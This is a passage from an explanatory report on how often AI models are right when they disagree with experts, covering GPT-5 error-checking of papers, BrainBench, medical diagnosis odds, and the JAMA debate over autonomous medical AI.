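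The researchers who wrote these papers would probably have conceded many of the mistakes at once, as with a misprint. The 83% may therefore not show how often the model is right when an expert, such as a physician defending a diagnosis, has thought about the question and still disagrees. The rate among serious claims would be more relevant, but the published counts are not detailed enough to calculate it exactly. GPT-5 labelled 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive. The share of its serious claims that were true is between 59%, if it gave the same label to all 53 unconfirmed claims, and 100%, if it gave it to none of them (both calculated here).

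The study's own authors checked the claims, dividing the papers among themselves at random. They had the expertise for this, but they had also built the tool. All the items they checked were claims from GPT-5, with no correct passages mixed in to test whether they confirmed claims too readily. They also don't describe asking the people who wrote the 60 papers, who might have defended some of the disputed passages. GPT-5 had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in each of the 60 papers, so the figure may not apply to its claims about other papers.

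False claims often had recognisable causes. In one paper, the letter Z stood for a set of probabilities, and GPT-5 reported a mistake because other papers usually use a different letter. In another, the software that converted the paper into text had dropped a square root sign, so GPT-5 objected to a formula that the paper didn't contain. Bianchi and colleagues found conversion errors fairly easy to recognise from GPT-5's explanation. An author who compares the model's quotation with her text would presumably catch most of them, and more than 83% of the remaining claims would be right.

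GPT-5 was less reliable at correcting mistakes than at finding them. For 240 of the confirmed mistakes, it proposed 207 corrections, of which 157 were right. That is 75.8% of the proposed corrections and 65% of the mistakes, though the abstract gives 75.8% as the share of mistakes correctly fixed. If these 240 are typical, only about 54% of all GPT-5's claims of a mistake were both true and accompanied by a correct fix (calculated here). An author should therefore treat such a claim as a reason to recheck the passage, and work out the correction herself.

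### Mistakes that models miss

The 83% also doesn't account for mistakes that GPT-5 missed. To estimate how many it misses, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of their team had written. GPT-5 found 60% of them on average. It found 67% of those in mathematics and 54% of those in cross-references. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, in a paper with ten mistakes it would make about seven claims, six of them correct, and miss four mistakes (calculated here).

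*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind in psychology. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten published papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

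These figures don't show how often a model's objections are right. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would have found nearly all the errors. Pooling the systems has the same drawback, because it collects their false objections along with their true ones. Both tests also used errors the researchers had invented, and real errors may be harder or easier to find.

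### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

The studies so far compare a model with something an expert wrote earlier. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave models and experts the same questions from BrainBench, a benchmark of 200 cases based on 2023 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each case pairs the real abstract with a version in which another neuroscientist changed the results, for example from an increase to a decrease, but kept the background and methods the same. The task is to pick the real abstract.

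The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on a case. The models were open ones from 2023 or earlier, such as Llama 2.

With only two options, one side is right in every disagreement. Applying the formula for bounds to the two averages shows that the models were right in 66% to 100% of disagreements. If errors were independent, the share would be 72%. Independence is a better assumption here than in most studies, because models and neuroscientists found different cases difficult. Their ratings of how hard each case was had an average correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. If errors overlapped as much as MIRA's and the physicians' did, the models would be right in 79% of disagreements. Against the more expert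 neuroscientists, they would be right in 69% if errors were independent (all percentages calculated here).

In BrainBench, Luo and colleagues calculated how well each model predicted the words in each version of an abstract, and counted the better-predicted version as the model's choice. They did not ask the models which version was real, so a neuroscientist who consults a chatbot would get a different kind of answer. Versions of the models trained for conversation did worse than the basic versions. A choice counted as right if it matched the published result, so a neuroscientist who doubted a finding that later fails to replicate still counts as wrong.

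The models may also have relied on features of the writing that have little to do with neuroscience. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Accuracy also fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. This suggests that a model can do well by learning statistical patterns without following the argument as a reader would. A neuroscientist who disagreed with such a model would have no reasoning to examine and could judge it only by its record of accuracy.

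### When the neuroscientist is confident

Some of the neuroscientists' disagreement with the models was useful, even though the models were more accurate on average. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used another 100 BrainBench cases, which GPT-4 had helped to write, and 503 judgments from neuroscientists. They combined each judgment with the choices of one or more Llama 2 chat models, giving more weight to whichever side was more confident. Adding a human improved every team of models.

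When a team consists of one model and one human, its answer can differ from the model's only when the human disagrees and the method sides with her. So if the team is more accurate than the model, she must have been right in more than half of the disagreements where the method took her side. Adding a human no longer reliably helped when the researchers ignored confidence, so the method depended on confidence to identify those cases.

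The table shows how accurate the neuroscientists were at each level of confidence. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes a hypothetical model that is right 80% of the time at every level, with errors independent of the neuroscientists'.

| Neuroscientist's confidence | Judgments | Neuroscientist right | Model's accuracy in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 174 | 63.2% | 70% |
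| Moderate | 185 | 66.5% | 67% |
| High | 144 | 81.9% | 47% |

An unsure neuroscientist should usually have accepted such a model's answer, while a highly confident one was slightly more likely to be right with her own. A model with 90% accuracy would be right in 67% of disagreements even with the highly confident group. Yáñez and colleagues also note that a human would have little to add to a vastly better model. Their three models date from 2023, when other models already scored higher on BrainBench.

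### Virology and very hard questions

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a model's results on the 107 questions that don't need images. The report also notes that the human reference score for a related test, on dangerous human pathogens, comes from questions specific to each expert and not from the whole test.

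Matching questions to experts makes the human score fairer, because a specialist in one virus shouldn't lose points for not knowing about another. But the model's score and the human score may then cover different questions. The formula for bounds requires both accuracies on the same cases, so a reader needs the model's score on each expert's own questions to use it.

On very hard tests, a model can outscore experts and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with them. In an invented example, a model is right on 45% of questions and the experts on 25%, with independent errors. When only one side is right, it is the model 71% of the time. But both are wrong on 41% of the questions. If their wrong answers always differ, those questions also count as disagreements, and the model is right in only 38% of all disagreements.

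### Law and other fields where experts dispute the answer

The questions in these examples all have an answer to find, but some exam questions don't. Zhai and colleagues classified the official answers to the questions that had not passed their first check. In physics, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, the experts could not decide whether the official answer was right for roughly two thirds to three quarters of these questions. When a model contradicts official answers like these, its accuracy in disagreement could be almost anything, depending on how one resolves the doubtful cases.

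Law has both kinds of question. The Colombian law questions mentioned earlier have an answer key, so a model's answers can be marked right or wrong. If a lawyer and a model predict how a court will rule, the ruling shows who was right, much as the published result does in BrainBench.

When a model disagrees with a judge about how to decide a case, it is hard to establish which of them is right. If the judge's ruling is the reference standard, the model is wrong in every disagreement by definition, as ChatGPT-4 was when the Italian tumour board's decisions were the standard. A higher court's decision would be more independent, but it exists only for cases that somebody appealed, which are likely to be unusual. A higher court may also reverse a ruling to change the law, even though the judge applied the earlier law correctly. A panel of lawyers could give its own verdict, but lawyers who favour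 a statute's literal text and lawyers who favour its purpose may side with different parties for good reasons.

In medicine, patients' outcomes could in principle show whose standard was better, but there may be no later event that could do the same for a dispute about what a vague statute means. A study of models and judges can still report how often they differ and which considerations each follows. It can report accuracy when they disagree only against a particular standard, and a reader who rejects that standard has no reason to accept the figure.

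## When should an expert give way to a model that disagrees?

An expert should give way when the model has usually been right in similar disagreements and she has no relevant information that it lacks. One finding missing from the model's input can reverse this, and so can a large difference in harm between the two possible mistakes. When neither answer is clearly safer, ordering a test or asking a colleague often works better than accepting the model's answer or keeping her own.

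### Turning the share into odds

MIRA alone was right in 48 cases, and the board-certified physicians alone were right in 18. If a similar physician disagrees with MIRA about a similar patient, and one of them is right, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that it is MIRA. A physician with nothing else to go on should therefore give way.

Suppose she then examines the patient and finds a sign that MIRA has no record of. The sign is five times as likely if her diagnosis is right as if MIRA's is. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, she divides the odds in favour of MIRA's diagnosis by five. They fall to about 0.53 to 1, which gives her own diagnosis a 65% chance of being right, so she should keep it. The 95% interval for MIRA's share ran from 61% to 82%. Even at 82%, the odds would fall to 0.9 to 1, still slightly in her favour.

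With these starting odds, a sign has to be more than 2.7 times as likely under her diagnosis as under the model's to make hers the more probable one. This threshold differs for other models and experts. In the lung clinic study, the physicians were right at least five times as often as ChatGPT-5.2 when the two disagreed, so a physician there could keep their own diagnosis without extra evidence.

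A hypothetical example shows how much the physician could gain by choosing when to keep her own diagnosis. It has 660 cases in which either she or MIRA is right, but not both, with the same starting odds. The sign appears in half of the patients she diagnosed correctly and in a tenth of those MIRA diagnosed correctly.

| | MIRA right | Physician right |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 48 | 90 |
| Sign absent | 432 | 90 |

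If the physician always gives way, she is right in 480 cases (73%). If she keeps her own answer only when she finds the sign, she is right in 522 (79%). When the sign is absent, the odds are 4.8 to 1 in MIRA's favour, so a physician who has looked for the sign and not found it has more reason to give way than one who never looked.

### Evidence the model has already seen

The calculation works only if the sign is new to the model. If the sign is a blood result that both MIRA and the physician have read, it has already influenced both answers. The record of 48 to 18 comes from disagreements of this kind, in which both sides had the same evidence and weighed it differently. If she divides by five again, her chance of being right appears to rise from 27% to 65%, although she has learned nothing new. She may feel that the result is decisive, but many of the physicians who were wrong in those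 48 cases presumably felt the same about some piece of evidence.

A physician can make a similar error by treating two findings that usually occur together as independent evidence. If fever and a raised inflammatory marker are each five times as likely under her diagnosis as under the model's, she can't divide the odds favoring the model's diagnosis by 25, because most patients with one finding would have the other anyway.

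She also has to consider what she would have diagnosed without the sign. If she would have agreed with MIRA, she should start from the odds for cases where MIRA and the physicians gave the same answer, instead of 48 to 18. That shared answer was right in at least 225 of 245 cases, or odds of about 11 to 1. Dividing by five still leaves odds of at least 2.25 to 1 in MIRA's favour (calculated here). A sign strong enough to justify keeping a diagnosis she had already reached may therefore be too weak to justify switching to a new one.

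If she tells a language model about the sign and asks again, she has to stop counting it herself.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far the two mistakes have counted equally. Suppose the physician thinks a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle, and MIRA's diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism. In invented units of harm, missing an embolism counts as 50, giving blood thinners to someone with a strain counts as 10, and a scan counts as 1. The scan gives the right result 90% of the time, whichever diagnosis is true. The table shows the average harm of each choice.

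| Chance of embolism | Hold: no treatment | Give way: treat at once | Scan and follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (before the bedside sign) | 36.4 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 35% (after the bedside sign) | 17.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Before the physician finds the sign, an embolism is likely enough that she should treat at once, since a scan that is wrong one time in ten would miss too many. After she finds it, she is probably right that there is no embolism, but withholding treatment is still the worst choice because a missed embolism does so much damage. Scanning is then better than either withholding treatment or treating at once.

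A general formula gives the minimum probability at which a dangerous diagnosis is worth testing for. Let *p* be the probability of the diagnosis, *M* the harm of missing it, *U* the harm of treating it needlessly and *c* the harm of the test itself. The test detects a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of patients without the condition.

- Testing beats holding when *p* > (*c* + *fU*) / (*sM* + *fU*).
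- Treating at once beats testing when *p* > ((1 − *f*)*U* − *c*) / ((1 − *f*)*U* + (1 − *s*)*M*).

In the example, the thresholds are 4% and 57%, so a physician who is 95% sure that the patient has a strain rather than an embolism should still order the scan. But the formula requires the probability of an embolism, and a model's suggestion of one doesn't establish that probability. If a model suggests an embolism in 100 disagreements and is right in three, scanning all 100 patients does more harm than good.

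A colleague's opinion can take the place of a test. Suppose he picks the right diagnosis of the two 80% of the time. Before the physician finds the sign, she has a 73% chance of being right if she gives way to MIRA and 80% if she follows him. After she finds it, she has a 65% chance if she holds to her own diagnosis and still 80% if she follows him, so his opinion helps more when the odds are closer to even. He has to judge without hearing about the sign, or she will count it twice. His errors also have to be independent of hers and MIRA's, which is an optimistic assumption.

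The physician and the model may both be wrong. A scan that rules out an embolism doesn't prove that the patient has a strain, and a colleague who works through the case from the beginning may reach a third diagnosis.

### Does private information justify overruling?

Physicians often justify overruling a model by saying they have information about the patient that the model lacks. Dr Schwamm, a physician interviewed in The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026), has learned to read subtle signs that people almost never write down. He says a chatbot can work only from the data it receives and "has no way to extract that information itself". This is no longer quite true, since MIRA and AMIE both ask questions, but neither can examine a real patient.

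*RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, believes AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". That may well be true of medical knowledge, but when the AI and a doctor disagree, the odds that the AI is right also depend on which of them has more information about the patient.

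In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest case for overruling a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be foolish to stick with the prediction, because the formula takes no account of his leg and nobody doubts that a broken leg keeps people at home. Evidence this strong can overturn almost any starting odds. Meehl worried that such cases are rare, and that people who are free to overrule a formula will do so on much weaker grounds.

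Two field studies suggest he was right to worry. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could hire against them. After the firms adopted the test, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, the ones who overruled the test more often had hires who left sooner. Length of stay is only part of what an employer wants, but if managers had mostly overruled the test on good information, their hires should have stayed at least as long.

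In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to evaluate the judges' decisions. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events.

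Neither study involved a language model, and the percentages may not carry over to medicine. The hiring test and the bail algorithm used fixed sets of facts, whereas a physician can give a language model almost any fact she can put into words. She can also order a test, while a judge has no test for whether a defendant will return to court. But the people in both studies were doing their real jobs and had information that the test or algorithm lacked, and most of them still did badly when they overruled it.

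Some physicians, though a minority, overrule the model successfully, which is a reason not to forbid overruling altogether. A hospital could track each physician's decisions and give more freedom to those who overrule well, but identifying them would take a long time. A physician who was right in 12 of 20 cases where they overruled the model could have a true success rate from 39% to 78% (95% interval, calculated here).

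### The *JAMA* essay

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their answer as "quite possibly", at least for parts of health care. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

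Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care using AI. His father, Vinod, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. A hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, points out that Emanuel is also a venture partner at a firm that invests in health care. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad answers that most essays in the journal come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to check the argument closely, but they don't refute it.

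The essay argues that AI already matches or beats physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease, and that once AI alone is better than people alone, adding a person makes the results worse. For the second claim, it relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), working together improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

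Adding a physician lowers accuracy when she rejects correct answers more often than she corrects wrong ones. This happened in the dermatology test, where physicians would have done better by always following CORA. So the second step is plausible for written questions. But in a written test the physician and the model get the same text, so the test measures the value of overruling the model when she has no private information. According to epocrates, nearly all of the essay's data come from vignettes and simulated tasks.

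Establishing the second step for ordinary care would require evidence that physicians who have read the AI's advice and examined the patient are still wrong more often than right when they overrule it. The hiring and bail studies make this believable, but they don't show it for physicians.

Some of the essay's evidence is also weaker than its conclusion requires. Its clinical example is the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone far outscored physicians who used it. Everett and colleagues later found no significant difference between AI alone and physicians using it. The essay dismisses the meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but the Goh trial is just as old. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor the best of either. That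 suggests physicians added little, not that they did harm.

Some of the evidence comes from real patients rather than simulations. Medical Economics describes a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. This is a clear benefit, but adjusting a dose is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

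### Can the AI gather the facts itself?

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often outperform physicians once someone has assembled the facts, and that physicians may then get in the way. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts. He cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which AI did much worse when laypeople consulted it than when it received a written case.

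*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler. They fairly object that the laypeople in Bean's study were describing someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache". They then cite the Cedars-Sinai visits as proof that AI can gather facts from real patients and outperform physicians who have its advice.

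The Cedars-Sinai study doesn't prove that, because many physicians may never have seen the advice. Some disagreements also arose because patients told the chat one thing and the physician another, which is close to the problem Wachter raised. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the study concluded only that a well-designed tool could improve decisions about common complaints.

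### The American Medical Association's reply

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies in the essay are simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradict its conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). The essay concedes much of the first point by listing the reliance on simulated encounters among its caveats. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) also says that such findings don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

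Whyte's objection shows that the essay hasn't proved its case, but it doesn't establish his own claim, quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that "Physicians have to be in the loop." To support that claim, the AMA would need evidence that patients do better when a physician can overrule the AI than when nobody can. If simulations are too artificial to show that AI is better alone, they are also too artificial to show that a physician makes it safer. Whyte also wrote that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". That may be true, but a physician who is indispensable for explaining a prognosis can still be wrong to overrule the AI's diagnosis.

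Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that both sides should look at what happens to patients. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved clinicians' documentation but had no clear effect on treatment failure. That result is a useful warning against treating better notes as better care, but the trial compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it can't show how AI would do alone.

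According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel replied to Whyte that the essay makes a forecast about the next four years. Today's evidence can't show whether the forecast is right, but the odds calculation shows what a better model would change. If the starting odds rose from 2.7:1 to 10:1, the bedside sign would reduce them to 2:1 in the model's favour. The physician should then give way, though a broken leg would still justify overruling the model.

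The AMA has since taken a more testable position, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" (quoted in Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Under that principle, an AI with a good enough record could do more on its own.

The AMA also wants laws to protect physicians from liability when they reject an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Without such protection, a physician who has found a decisive fact missing from the model's data might give way to avoid a lawsuit. But a law that protected every refusal would also cover a physician who overruled good advice on a hunch.
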